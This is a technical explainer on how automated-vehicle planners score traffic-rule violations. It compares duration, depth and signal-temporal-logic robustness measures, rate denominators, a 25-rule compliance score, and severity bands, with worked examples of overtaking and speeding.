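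Moving further out of its lane can increase a car's time in violation, because the car needs longer to return. But this adds no time if the car moves out and back while an obstacle is keeping it out of the lane anyway. If the car is alongside the obstacle for 3 s and can move sideways at 1 m/s, it can drift another 1.5 m out and back in that time without changing its score.

Speed has a larger effect. Suppose a car needs 30 m of road in the opposite lane to get past a stationary obstacle, or has to gain 30 m on a tractor moving at 8 m/s. The last column assumes braking at 5 m/s².

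| Car's speed | Time in opposite lane, stationary obstacle | Time in opposite lane, tractor | Distance in opposite lane, tractor | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 3.0 s | 15 s | 150 m | 10 m |
| 12 m/s | 2.5 s | 7.5 s | 90 m | 14 m |
| 16 m/s | 1.9 s | 3.8 s | 60 m | 26 m |

Behind the tractor, an extra 2 m/s halves the score. The 2013 simulations couldn't reveal this incentive because the car's speed never changed.

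The incentive to go faster is partly reasonable, because a car should spend as little time as possible facing oncoming traffic, and German law permits overtaking only at a substantially higher speed than the vehicle being passed. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* cites a court ruling that put the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. But as when duration scores a speed limit, going faster always improves the score. If the lane rule ranks above the speed limit, the planner will accept any amount of speeding to save a tenth of a second in the opposite lane. Ranking the speed limit higher prevents that. Another option is to count metres in the opposite lane instead of seconds, which gives 30 m for the stationary obstacle at every speed. This also weakens the incentive to speed when overtaking the tractor, but doesn't remove it.

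Later planners have often dropped labels altogether. Linear temporal logic, the formal language behind the 2013 rules, only determines whether a drive obeys a rule. Halder and Althoff (2022), in *Minimum-Violation Velocity Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints*, object that engineers then have to find a violation metric by hand. They use *signal temporal logic*, which works on measured quantities, and sum the depth of the violation over time. Halder and colleagues likewise consider the reliance on added measures a severe limit on how usable the older planners are. (Signal temporal logic has a time-based score as well, called time robustness.)

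### One charge or a running meter

Duration is a poor score for a rule like the one against overtaking on the right. In the earlier example, the car was alongside for 2 s and scored 2. If it had passed twice as fast, it would have scored 1, even though it would still have overtaken on the wrong side and probably frightened the other driver more.

Line crossings have the same problem. In the level of unsafety, a crossing is a pair of neighbouring segments on different sides of the line, and removing a single crossing with the least deleted time means deleting the shorter segment. In the 10-second drive, deleting the 3 s in the opposite lane removes both crossings, so together they score 3. A swerve over the line and back in half a second would score only 0.5. Reyes Castro and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by adding a fixed amount to the score per crossing, however long it took.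 *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems* (2020) includes this exception in the definition, so an unsafe state adds its duration to the score and an unsafe transition always adds 1.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) report in *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning* that the 2013 formulation could not distinguish violations that incur one penalty from violations that accumulate penalties over time. Schluter, Schillinger and Bürger (2018) added an explicit symbol for a violation to make this distinction in *On the Design of Penalty Structures for Minimum-Violation LTL Motion Planning*.

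Esterle and colleagues add a fixed penalty for each violation of a rule of the form "never do this", then reset the rule's automaton to its starting state. Without the reset, the automaton would stay stuck after the first violation, and a second illegal overtake would add nothing to the total penalty.

The total penalty measures different things for different rules. After an illegal overtake, the whole sequence must occur again before the automaton adds another penalty, so the total reflects the number of illegal overtakes. For a rule about the present moment, such as keeping a safe distance, the automaton resets and adds a penalty at every time step while the car is too close, so the total grows with the duration of the violation.

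The total penalty for tailgating grows with the number of time steps, while an illegal overtake incurs one penalty at any step length. Halving the step length therefore doubles the penalty for tailgating relative to overtaking. Multiplying every penalty by the step length would correct this for tailgating but shrink the overtaking penalty as steps get shorter, so the correction has to apply only to rules whose penalties accumulate over time. Esterle and colleagues leave the dependence on step length to future work.

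They tested their planner in dense merging traffic, with starting positions from real recordings. When the planner had no penalty for failing to merge in turn, about a quarter of the simulated cars broke that rule. With penalties for both merging and safe distance, no cars broke it, whichever of the two rules ranked higher, and most also kept a safe distance. The distance violations came from cars that were too close when the simulation began. Since the reported figure is the share of cars that ever broke the rule, a car that opened the gap within a second counts the same as one that tailgated throughout.

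A single penalty suits an illegal overtake because the offence is the whole manoeuvre. Counting infractions, as the CARLA driving benchmark does, follows the same logic. A penalty per second suits straddling a lane line. If the car were penalised only once per crossing, staying over the line would add no penalty after the first instant, and a car that expected to cross again soon would have a reason to stay there. Driving in the oncoming lane probably deserves both penalties, since pulling out and staying out are each dangerous. The simulated car had both, but it still stayed out between obstacles because its penalty for crossing was so large compared with its penalty per unit of time.

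### What to divide by

The denominator of a violation rate matters most for rules that apply only now and then. Suppose the rule in the 10-second drive applies only beside a solid line, and the line runs for 4 s of the drive, including the 3 s in the opposite lane. The car broke the rule for 30 percent of the drive but for 75 percent of the time when the rule applied. If the car then drives lawfully for another 90 s on a road without a solid line, the first figure falls to 3 percent and the second stays at 75. The two are linked by

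rate over all time = share of time the rule applies × rate while it applies.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* covers recorded traffic from a merging area in Germany and one in China. Its rule for safe lane changes requires a safe distance to the vehicle behind and applies only at the instant when a car changes lanes. Violations of this rule made up a negligible share of the full recording but occurred in roughly one in four lane changes in both countries.

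The rule on safe distance to the vehicle ahead always applies, so its violation rate is the same over the full recording as over applicable time, about 8 percent in Germany and 4 percent in China. Tailgating looks like a far bigger problem than unsafe lane changes when measured over the full recording, but over applicable time the German drivers broke the lane-change rule about three times as often as the distance rule.

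For sequences of events, the study counts vehicles. About 1 percent failed to merge in turn in the German recording, and more than 2 percent in the Chinese one. Counting vehicles works well for a merge, which each vehicle makes once, but a vehicle that overtook on the right five times would count the same as one that did so once.

Dividing by applicable time also has drawbacks. The rate is undefined if the rule never applies, and with a single lane change it can only be 0 or 100 percent. Publishing the rate alongside the share of time when the rule applied would let readers see how much evidence there is.

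### A compliance score for 25 rules

In July 2026, Hajieghrary and colleagues published a compliance score covering 25 rules. Each rule's score is the share of all steps without a violation, or one minus the share in violation, so a rule that seldom applies scores high "almost automatically".

Hajieghrary and colleagues simulated 150 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, each about 18.7 s long, and compared their controller with a replay of the recorded human driver. On the 16 safety and traffic rules that don't refer to the human's path, the controller scored 93.6 percent and the human 93.7. Before rounding, the controller was 0.04 percentage points behind, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.07 points worse to 0.52 better. A simple reactive controller scored 91.8 percent, and a planner that chooses among 15 candidate plans scored 91.5. When the researchers weighted all four priority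 tiers of their own controller equally, its gap to the human grew to 0.91 points.

Two other rules measure how closely the car follows the human's recorded path. The controller scored 10.1 points lower on these, but they measure imitation, since the replay gets 100 percent by definition. Hajieghrary and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting them separately.

The controller and the human nearly tie on the 16 rules because their differences cancel out. The controller did 2.6 points better on following headway and 1.9 better on lateral clearance, but 2.9 points worse on staying off non-traversable surfaces, 2.3 worse on the speed limit and 2.1 worse on staying on the drivable surface. One point is about 0.19 s of a scenario, so the controller averaged roughly half a second per scenario over the road edge, which the human almost never crossed. Those three deficits came from the half of the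 scenarios in which the controller's path differed most from the human's. The average gives a second over the road edge the same weight as a second of short headway. Part of the gain in headway may also exist only because a replayed human can't react to the simulated traffic.

A high score can hide frequent violations when a rule rarely applies. The controller scored 98.79 percent on stop signs although its objective had no term for them. If the stop sign rule applied during 5 percent of all steps, that score would mean a violation in 24 percent of the applicable steps, and if it applied during 2 percent, in 60 percent of them.

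At the other extreme, the human scored only 55 percent on lateral clearance and 86 percent on headway. The evaluator requires 1.25 m of clearance and a headway of 2.5 s, and these strict thresholds are a more likely cause of the low scores than the denominator, which Hajieghrary and colleagues largely blame. Including steps where a rule doesn't apply in the denominator can only raise compliance. The human broke the clearance rule in 45 percent of all steps, so the violation rate over applicable steps must be at least that high.

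A car that never moves would also do well on many of these rules. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest adding a measure of progress along the route. Their controller gets 0.91 on this measure, the human driver gets 0.93, and a stationary car gets close to zero. The score used for their results does not include it.

The stop-sign rule has the same problem of scoring a single event by its duration. It counts a violation at every step in which the car is within 5 m of the sign and moving faster than 0.5 m/s. Taken literally, this penalises a driver who stops correctly. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² and halts at the sign takes about 1.7 s to slow to 0.5 m/s within those 5 m, or about 17 violating steps. A car that runs the sign at 15 m/s covers the same distance in a third of a second, or three steps, and gets the better score. A single penalty for failing to stop would rank the two correctly.

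## Lane departure around a broken-down car, scored by depth, time or both

When a car has broken down in the lane ahead, an automated car can wait behind it, cross the left line to pass and then return, or pass and stay out of the lane. Signal temporal logic, which works on measured distances instead of labels, can score how far the car crosses the line, how long it stays across, or a mixture of the two. Halder and colleagues compared eleven such scores in 2026, with this manoeuvre as their running example.

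### How signal temporal logic scores a lane rule

A rule in signal temporal logic starts from a *predicate*, a condition that some measured quantity is at least zero. For the left lane line, the quantity can be the margin between the line and the car's left side, which is +0.4 m when that side is 0.4 m inside the line and −1 m when it is 1 m over.

Words such as "and", "always" and "eventually" combine predicates into rules. In the standard scoring method, "and" takes the smallest score among its parts, "always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" takes the largest score over time. The result is the rule's robustness, which is positive if the trajectory obeys the rule and negative if it breaks the rule. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this method as the most common one in testing and monitoring.

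The lane rule reads "always inside the left line and inside the right line", so its robustness is the smallest margin to either line at any instant. If the car leaves the lane, that is the peak excess with a minus sign. This standard score has the name *space robustness*, because it measures distance and ignores time. To turn a robustness score into a violation metric, Halder and colleagues drop the positive values and reverse the sign:

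violation score = −min(0, robustness).

### Two overtakes with the same peak

The rules in the running example are, in order of priority, to avoid collisions, to make progress eventually and to stay in lane. Two of the trajectories pass the broken-down car, make similar progress and cross the left line by the same maximum distance, but one then returns to its lane and the other stays out. Space robustness gives both the same lane score. If they also tie on progress, which can happen because the planner uses severity bands, there is no lower-priority rule to separate them, and the planner cannot rank the trajectory that returns above the other.

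The tie gets worse once the car is outside its lane. If it is 1 m over the line when it replans, every available plan starts there, so every peak is at least 1 m. A plan that heads straight back scores 1, and so does a plan that stays 1 m over throughout. The peak still penalizes plans that go further out, but returning to the lane no longer scores better than staying 1 m over.

Halder and Althoff had encountered the same problem with speed limits in 2022. Two of the three speed profiles they drew exceed the limit by the same maximum amount, but only one then slows to a legal speed. Space robustness scores the two equally, which they called counterintuitive. They redefined "always" in their planner to give the negative of the excess integrated over time, instead of the value at the worst instant. They were planning speeds for an autonomous shuttle and had written all 32 of its rules in the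 form "always …", so the new definition applied to all of them.

A drawback of the change is that logically equivalent rules can get different scores. "Always in lane" and "not eventually out of lane" mean the same thing, and the standard arithmetic scores them the same. After the redefinition, the first gives the integrated excess, but the second still gives the peak because it doesn't contain the word "always". An engineer who rewrites a rule in an equivalent form can therefore change how the car drives.

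Another option is to keep the metric and add a rule, such as "eventually return to the lane and stay there". That would distinguish the two overtakes, but someone has to think of the rule in advance and write similar ones for speed, clearance and anything else the car might fail to restore.

### Counting steps instead of metres

Time robustness replaces the distance with a number of time steps. In the *left-time* version, the score at each step is the number of further steps for which the car stays on the same side of the line, negated if the car is outside the lane. The score for "always" is the worst of these values, which occurs at the first sample of the longest departure. If that departure lasts ten samples, the score is −9, because nine more samples follow the first.

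The *right-time* version counts backwards instead of forwards. The *combined-time* version counts in both directions and stops at the nearer end of the departure. Its worst value is therefore in the middle of a departure, and is only −4 for a departure lasting ten samples.

All three formulas have a minor flaw in that they score a departure lasting a single sample as 0, the same as no violation, because it has no further steps to count.

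Time robustness can also show how far timing can slip before a rule is broken, which explains its name better. For example, a hospital rule might require staff to measure a patient's blood pressure between 10 and 20 minutes after an injection, and the measure would show how much earlier or later they could do so before they break the rule. Silvetti et al. (2026) tested a robustness measure on drone surveillance and on a smart hospital and found that it correlated with tolerance to timing noise. The positive values matter for this use because they express slack. A planner that has to break a rule uses only the negative values, which for the lane rule give the length of a departure.

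With plans of 16 samples, 0.2 s apart, left-time robustness scores an overtake that is outside the lane for 5 samples −4 and one that is outside for 12 samples −11, so the two no longer tie. But a departure of 5 samples scores −4 whether the car is 10 cm or 2 m over the line. And if the car starts outside its lane, every plan that doesn't bring it completely back by the last sample gets the same score, so a car with 10 cm left to go ties with one that is driving further away.

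### Averages over the plan

Averages over all samples avoid both kinds of tie, provided they include the depth. *Enhanced Traffic Rule Monitoring Using Model-Predictive and Duration-Aware Robustness* (2025), by Finkeldei, Wolf and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), proposes two scores that depend on how long a violation lasts, one of which also counts depth. An older score, the *power mean*, covers a range of possibilities. In the table, e is the excess at a sample and z is the number of samples in the plan.

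| Measure | Violation score for an "always" rule | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | (number of samples with e > 0) / z | duration divided by the length of the plan |
| Duration-severity | (sum of e) / z | integrated excess divided by the length of the plan |
| Power mean | ((sum of e^ν) / z)^(1/ν) | the root of the power-family score, averaged over the plan |

Duration corresponds to a power of 0 and duration-severity to a power of 1. Halder and colleagues set ν to 2 in their experiments, which makes the power mean a root mean square. The trade-offs from the speeding examples therefore apply here too, with depth in place of speed.

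Two of the eleven measures, duration-severity and the arithmetic-geometric mean, use the same formula whenever the car breaks the rule. They differ only in how they score trajectories that obey it, and a violation metric discards those scores.

One measure in the comparison looks like an average but behaves like the peak. *Smooth robustness* replaces the minimum with a formula that has no sharp corners, because many optimisation methods need to calculate slopes:

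−(1/10) × ln(sum of e^(−10m)),

where m is the margin at each sample in metres, e is here the base of natural logarithms, and 10 is the setting from the experiments. One sample at 1 m over the line gives a violation score of about 1.00, and ten samples at the same depth give 1.23. Ten times the duration adds only 23 percent to the score, so returning early makes very little difference.

Smooth robustness can also penalise a car that never leaves its lane. If the car stays 0.1 m inside the line for all 16 samples, the formula gives −0.18, which counts as a violation. The car has to stay 0.28 m inside the line to score zero. Halder and colleagues allow such measures in their planner because they require only that every violation gets a penalty, not that every lawful trajectory avoids one. An engineer may welcome the extra buffer, but it grows with the number of samples in the plan.

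### Averaging parts that have nothing to do with each other

In logic, "always in lane" means "in lane at step 0, and in lane at step 1, and so on." Most of the averaging measures therefore use the same operation for "always" and "and." An engineer who adopts one of these measures to account for time also averages across the separate parts of a rule.

Halder and colleagues object to this with an example. A trajectory severely violates one part of a two-part requirement, with a score of −100, and just satisfies the other, with a score of 0.1. The standard minimum is −100. The power mean with ν = 1 treats the 0.1 as zero and averages the two, which gives −50, so meeting an unrelated condition halves the measured violation. With ν = 2, the score would be −71.

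Halving a score is harmless if it happens to every trajectory, because their order doesn't change. Under the lane rule, for example, a car that is 1 m over the left line is still inside the right one, so averaging the two violations, 1 m and 0 m, gives 0.5 m. Every other departure is halved in the same way.

The order can change when trajectories break different numbers of parts. For example, the trajectory above scores −100 and 0.1, and another might score −60 on both parts. The second ranks higher by the minimum (−60 against −100), but the first ranks higher by the average (about −50 against −60). Either ranking could be reasonable in some situations, but the engineer only wanted to measure how long a violation lasts and has chosen between them unintentionally.

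Adding a part that the car always satisfies also dilutes the average. If a third part requires the car's speed to stay below 500 km/h, for example, the −50 becomes −33, even though the car drives exactly as before.

The minimum has a practical advantage here because its value comes from one condition at one instant, and an engineer who wants to know why a drive scored badly can look up both. *FixDrive* uses robustness in this way. From the record of a bad drive, it picks out the moment when the car broke the rule and a near miss a few steps earlier, then gives images of both to a language model that suggests a repair to the car's driving strategy.

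For the shuttle's rules, the 2022 redefinition already prevents an unrelated condition from diluting a violation, because it adds up violations over time for "always" but keeps the minimum for "and". Its weakness is that equivalent rules can get different scores. Halder and colleagues chose a different solution and didn't include the 2022 redefinition among their eleven measures, so their experiments don't show which is better.

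### Adding depth and time for one condition at a time

Their solution leaves "and", "always" and "eventually" with the standard minimum and maximum. Depth and time come together earlier, in the score of each predicate. The new measure, *space-left-time robustness*, gives the predicate at step k the score

± max over τ of (w × τ/K + |p(k + τ)|).

Here p is the margin, K is the number of steps in the plan and w is a weight that the engineer sets. The maximum covers every τ for which the car stays on the same side of the line from step k to step k + τ. The sign is plus if the car is inside at step k and minus if it is outside. During a departure, the formula adds the time since step k to the depth at each later moment and keeps the largest total.

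The depth has to enter as an absolute value, shown by the two bars. With the signed margin, going further over the line would reduce the score. A single sample at 1 m over the line would even score −1 × (0 − 1) = +1, which would mean the car obeyed the rule. With the bars it scores −1, so the single-sample departures that time robustness misses get a penalty.

In the two-part example, the standard minimum passes on a predicate's score of −100 unchanged. Halder and colleagues consider this easier to understand and trace than an average. They took the idea from a combined space-time robustness that dates from 2010, and they know of no planner that has optimised it. Others have multiplied depth by time, much as in nuTonomy's third speeding score.

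### One metre or a fifth of a second

The weight w sets how much time counts relative to depth. In the traffic experiments, both w and K were 15, so each further step outside the lane added 1 to the score, as did each metre of depth. Since a step lasted 0.2 s, a full second outside the lane counted as much as 5 m of depth, more than the lane's 4 m width.

At this setting, the depth in the middle of an ordinary departure has no effect on the score. Suppose the car drifts over the line and back with depths of

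0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05 m

at ten consecutive samples. At the sixth sample, 5 steps plus 0.5 m make 5.5. At the last, 9 steps plus 0.05 m make 9.05, which is the largest total and so the score. If the car goes twice as far over the line at every sample, the score rises only to 9.1. Duration-severity would double.

The last sample gives the largest total whenever the depth shrinks by less than 1 m per step. This happens when the car moves back sideways at less than 5 m/s, as practically every car does. The score is then the duration of the departure plus the depth just before the car gets back.

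A smaller weight restores the influence of depth. With w = 1.5, each step adds only 0.1, and the two departures score 1.05 and 1.5. At w = 0, the measure is space robustness again. Halder and colleagues used the same w for all 12 of their rules, although the predicates have different units. If the speed rule works in m/s, a fifth of a second of speeding counts as much as going another 3.6 km/h over the limit, an equivalence that results from the units rather than a judgement of severity. Halder and colleagues leave normalising the predicates to future work.

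### Twenty-one hand-made trajectories

Halder and colleagues compared the measures by drawing 21 trajectories by hand at each of two moments in the overtaking manoeuvre, in a lane 6 m wide. They wanted to know whether trajectories that describe different manoeuvres would score differently under each measure.

At the second moment, the car has to return to its lane, and trajectories 10 to 20 turn right, towards it. Space robustness gives all eleven the same value, as expected, because none of them goes further out than the car already is. Combined-time robustness does worse and distinguishes only trajectories 18 to 20, which get the whole car back inside the lane. The plain duration score behaves similarly. Smooth robustness gives trajectories 12 to 20 nearly identical values, which fits the small effect of duration in its formula.

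The power mean, duration-severity and space-left-time robustness separate the trajectories well. The first two are averages, so any movement towards the lane reduces the sum. If a plan starts outside the lane and doesn't return within its 15 steps, its space-left-time robustness score is normally 15 plus the depth at the last sample. A plan that ends 0.3 m outside scores 15.3, and one that ends 1.2 m outside scores 16.2. The depth term adds little to the total, but it separates plans that time robustness scores equally.

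At the first moment, combined-time robustness can't distinguish trajectories 7 to 13, which all stay in the lane. Halder and colleagues consider this a drawback, but it shouldn't affect their planner, because every trajectory that obeys the rule has a violation score of zero, whatever its robustness. Any of the measures that never penalise lawful driving would therefore produce the same tie.

### An ambulance at a busy intersection

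A tie between trajectories doesn't necessarily lead to bad driving, since lower-ranked rules or chance may pick a sensible one. Halder and colleagues therefore also used several of the measures to control a simulated car.

The car has to turn left at an intersection. An ambulance approaches from behind, cars with priority come from both sides, and an impatient driver later cuts in. Making way for the ambulance ranks third among the 12 rules and staying in lane ranks sixth, so the car should temporarily leave its lane. It plans 3 s ahead and replans every 0.2 s, 70 times in all. At each replan, the planner tries about 11,000 random variations over 20 rounds, increasingly concentrating on the better ones.

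With space-left-time robustness, the car quickly moved right, let the ambulance pass and returned. This quick movement fits a score that weights time heavily. The lane score became positive after the 45th replan, 9 s into the run, and stayed positive. The car later planned to cross the intersection and had to brake hard when the impatient driver pulled out in front of it.

With combined-time robustness, the car drove off the road to make way and never came back. The 3 s planning window is a likely cause. If none of the plans the car tries gets it fully back into the lane in that time, they all tie on the lane rule, however close they come. The car then chooses between them using lower rules about right of way, speed, traffic flow, acceleration and schedule, none of which favors returning. The same tie occurs at the next replan, possibly with the car further from the lane.

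Space robustness caused a milder problem. The car did turn back after making way for the ambulance, but its lane score stayed negative once it had first left the lane. The other measures behaved much like space-left-time robustness.

The run shows that combined-time robustness can fail in a realistic planner, but it covers only one scenario with one group of settings, so it can't show how often that would happen. A longer planning window would probably make this failure less likely, since more plans would have time to finish returning to the lane.

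The experiments don't establish which measure produces the best driving. Halder and colleagues chose not to compare the quality of the resulting trajectories, because it depends heavily on the settings and the rules. They found that scores based on depth alone or time alone can fail to distinguish trajectories, while three scores that combine the two distinguish them well. Duration-severity, which is only the integrated excess divided by the length of the plan, did as well on that test as the new measure.

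### What the extra calculation costs

Halder and colleagues also measured computing times over 1,750 traffic scenarios. The number of calls is how many times the program looks up the margin for one trajectory.

| Measure | Calls | Time to score the lane rule (µs) | Total time per replan (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 16 | 0.87 | 355 |
| Duration | 16 | 0.91 | 357 |
| Duration-severity | 16 | 0.89 | 356 |
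| Power mean | 16 | 1.05 | 367 |
| Combined-time | 95 | 1.62 | 373 |
| Space-left-time | 100 | 1.64 | 377 |

Space robustness and the averages use each of the 16 margins once. The time-based measures start again from every sample and follow the trajectory until the car changes sides, which can take up to 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 lookups. The program stores calculated margins, so repeated lookups are fast, and scoring the lane rule takes about twice as long instead of six times as long.

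For 11,000 trajectories, the extra 0.77 µs adds about 8 ms per rule if the program scores them one after another. The total time rises by 22 ms, or 6 percent, which is less than the usual variation of about 40 ms between scenarios. The relative gap is even smaller for rules whose predicates take longer to compute, such as collision checks that compare the shapes of vehicles. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to choose one measure over another. All the totals exceed the 200 ms between replans, so even with space robustness, this implementation would need to be faster to drive a real car at that rate.

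### Splitting a departure to halve its score

Keeping the standard "always" has a side effect that doesn't appear in the overtaking example. "Always" takes only the worst value in the plan. For space-left-time robustness, that value comes from a single unbroken departure, so any other departure that scores no higher doesn't change the plan's score.

The scores in the next table follow from the paper's formulas, with w = 15 and a plan of 15 steps (16 samples), but do not appear in the paper. Only the left line counts, and the depth is constant during each departure.

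| Departure | Space | Left-time | Duration | Duration-severity | Power mean (ν = 2) | Space-left-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m over for 5 samples | 1 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 5 |
| 1 m over for 10 samples | 1 | 9 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 10 |
| 1 m over for 5 samples, twice | 1 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 5 |
| 2 m over for 5 samples | 2 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 6 |

One departure of 10 samples scores 9 + 1 = 10 on the new measure. If the car briefly returns to its lane and so makes two departures of 5 samples, each scores 4 + 1 = 5, and the score under "always" is 5. The score halves even though the car spends just as long outside the lane and goes just as far over the line. A single departure of 5 samples also scores 5, so the second departure adds nothing. The three averages give the one long departure and the two short ones the same score, and penalise both more than one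 short departure.

A planner can exploit this when there are two broken-down cars with a gap between them. Pulling into the gap for a single sample, or 0.2 s, would halve the score if it split the departure into two equally long parts. The opposite happened in the simulations that used the level of unsafety, where a high penalty for crossing the line kept the car in the oncoming lane between obstacles. Returning to the lane makes sense if the gap is long enough to be useful, but weaving in and out of a short gap adds two lane crossings and makes the car harder for other drivers to predict.

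The farther the car is over the line, the less often it can split the departure by returning to its lane. Returning from 1 m over takes time and hard steering, while a car only 5 cm over needs just a slight correction. At w = 15, the shallow departure is worth splitting because nearly all of its score comes from time.

Sensor noise can split a departure too. If the car is 5 cm over the line for 11 samples, the departure scores 10.05. If an error in the sixth sample places the car just inside the line, the longest stretch is 5 samples and the score falls to 4.05. The same error would reduce duration-severity by only an eleventh.

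One fairly simple remedy is to add up the scores of separate departures instead of reporting only the worst. In the table, this gives 10 for both the single long departure and the two short ones, though it means changing "always" after all. Another is to treat a departure as unfinished until the car is some distance inside the line or has been inside for some time, similar to the exit tolerance that Foretellix's checker applies to speeding. This stops noise and brief returns from resetting the count, but a second departure after a proper return still adds nothing to the score unless it is worse than the first.

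## Severity bands in a planner and stepped fines for speeding

An engineer who ranks clearance above the speed limit probably doesn't want an extra millimetre of clearance to justify unlimited speeding. Lexicographic order with continuous scores allows that, as Halder and colleagues showed with the pairs (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where a difference of 0.001 on the top rule overrides a difference of 98 on the next. Their planner therefore groups scores into severity bands and compares the bands. Many countries fine speeding drivers in similar steps, so there is some evidence on how people behave when a range of violations carries the same fine.

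### From scores to bands

Band 0 contains only the score 0, so even the smallest violation ranks below obeying the rule. Each later band starts just above the previous one and includes its upper threshold, except the last band, which has no upper limit. For speeding, thresholds at 5, 10 and 20 km/h would put excesses of 0.5 and 1 km/h in band 1, 10 km/h in band 2 and 30 km/h in band 4.

Bands also let the planner combine all its rules into one whole number. In the example of the broken-down car, Halder and colleagues give collisions one band, progress six and lane keeping three. The number is

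32 × collision band + 4 × progress band + lane band.

The lane band is at most 3, so it can never outweigh one band of progress. Lane and progress together total at most 27, which is less than one collision.

| Trajectory | Collision band | Progress band | Lane band | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the car and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes and stays out | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
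| Passes, gets furthest and stays out | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Keeps to its lane but makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Continuous scores generally don't allow such a number. The usual alternative is to optimise one rule at a time while holding all higher-priority rules at their best values. In 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, this method found no plan in 51 percent of cases. In the rest, it took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for the single-number method, and the two methods' plans were about equally good.

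Treating small differences in violation scores as ties can make a planner's ranking circular. Suppose differences below 0.5 on the top rule count as ties, and three plans score (3.0, 3), (3.4, 2) and (3.8, 1) on the top and lower rules, where lower scores are better. The plan at 3.4 ties with the one at 3.0 on the top rule and beats it on the lower rule, and the plan at 3.8 beats the one at 3.4 in the same way. But the plan at 3.0 beats the one at 3.8 on the top rule, because a difference of 0.8 is too large to count as a tie. Fixed bands prevent this because each score belongs to exactly one band.

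### Preserved, tied or inverted

Bands can affect a comparison between two plans, such as (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), in three ways. If a threshold separates 3.005 from 3.006, the order stays the same and (3.005, 100) still wins. If 3.005 and 3.006 share a band but 100 and 2 do not, the order flips and (3.006, 2) wins. If 100 and 2 also share a band, the plans tie.

The engineer often wants an inversion. In the overtaking example, the trajectory that gets furthest would win on continuous scores because of its small lead in progress. Bands remove that lead, so a trajectory that strays less wins on the lane rule.

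Bands make this oversensitivity much rarer, but a difference of 0.001 can still decide the whole comparison when the two scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold. If bands are 1 unit wide and scores are equally likely to fall anywhere within them, this happens in about one in a thousand comparisons between scores 0.001 apart.

### Eight requirements that pull in opposite directions

Halder and colleagues measured how far bands move a planner from strict priority, using a problem simple enough to solve exactly. A point starts at 0 on a line and makes eight moves of at most 1.35 units each. It should be below a given value after the first move, at or above another value after the second, and so on, alternating between the two kinds of requirement. Earlier requirements rank higher. The point's position after one move limits where it can go next, so any slack on one requirement affects the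 lower-ranked ones.

In the example, each requirement has five bands, with thresholds at 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. The bands are wide for a point that moves at most 1.35 at a time. The banded solution breaks requirement 2 by more than it has to, which lets it meet requirement 3. Under strict priority, meeting requirement 3 is impossible.

The researchers summarised the difference as an error. For each requirement, they took the worst violation among the solutions that tie for best under the bands and subtracted the smallest violation under strict priority. They set negative results to zero and averaged over the eight requirements, which gave 0.9 units, or two-thirds of a full move. Meeting requirement 3 therefore doesn't offset larger violations of other requirements. The error measures distance from strict priority, not whether the banded solution is a worse compromise. Some of the 0.9 may come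 from trades that an engineer would introduce bands to allow.

Halder and colleagues then varied the total number of bands from 8 to 160 in the same example, trying 10,000 random ways of dividing each total among the requirements. The error of the best division they found fell as the total rose. They also compared giving every requirement the same number of bands, giving more to high priorities and giving more to low priorities. Favouring high priorities worked better with fewer than 40 bands in total, and equal numbers worked best of the three from 40 upwards. This is probably because coarse bands for the top requirement disturb every requirement below it, while adding bands at the top helps little once they are narrow.

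In a further test of 10,000 scenarios with randomly drawn limits, the average error fell considerably as the number of bands grew, for every pattern tested. This supports using a moderately large number of evenly distributed bands if the aim is to stay close to strict priority.

In the traffic simulations, 10 of the 12 rules had 31 bands each. The rule against collisions had only one, so its penalty was either 0 or 1, and a light bump counted the same as a full-speed crash. Dividing collisions into a few bands by impact energy would separate the two, and Halder and colleagues note that other divisions are possible.

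### Free violation inside a band

Within a band, a larger violation costs nothing. If a lower-ranked rule gains from it, the planner moves to the band's upper edge.

Suppose a car has to exceed the speed limit by at least 6 km/h to finish overtaking before an oncoming truck arrives. The planner ranks avoiding collisions above the speed limit, and the speed limit above keeping to a schedule. If it scores speeding by the exact peak excess, the car goes 6 km/h over. If it instead uses bands with thresholds at 5, 10 and 20 km/h, all plans that peak between 6 and 10 km/h over tie on the speed rule. The planner then chooses the plan that best keeps to the schedule, so the car goes 10 km/h over. The car can also stay at that speed for the rest of the plan without worsening its score on the speed rule.

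In general, let v be the smallest violation the car can achieve and u the upper edge of the band that contains v. If a lower rule always improves as the violation grows, the car chooses u, and the bands have added

u − v

to the violation. The addition is always less than the width of the band, and on average half of it if v is equally likely to fall anywhere inside.

The size of the benefit makes no difference. Saving a tenth of a second justifies the extra 4 km/h, but saving ten minutes does not justify going from 10 to 10.1. By choosing the width of a band, an engineer decides how much extra violation the planner may accept for any lower-ranked gain. A squared penalty leaves only very small violations nearly unpenalized, and a linear penalty with a large enough weight leaves none unpenalized.

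The first and last bands need particular care. A car that can obey the speed limit will do so, since band 0 is separate. But if something forces it over by 0.1 km/h, going 5 km/h over is no worse under the speed rule. The last band has no upper edge, so a car that must exceed the limit by 21 km/h gains nothing on the speed rule by staying less than 100 km/h over.

Narrower bands leave less room for a violation to worsen without added penalty. If a speed rule's thresholds ran evenly up to 10 m/s, each of 31 bands would be a third of a metre per second wide, or 1.2 km/h. Bands that narrow would also bring back some of the original problem, because any difference of more than 1.2 km/h would again override every lower rule.

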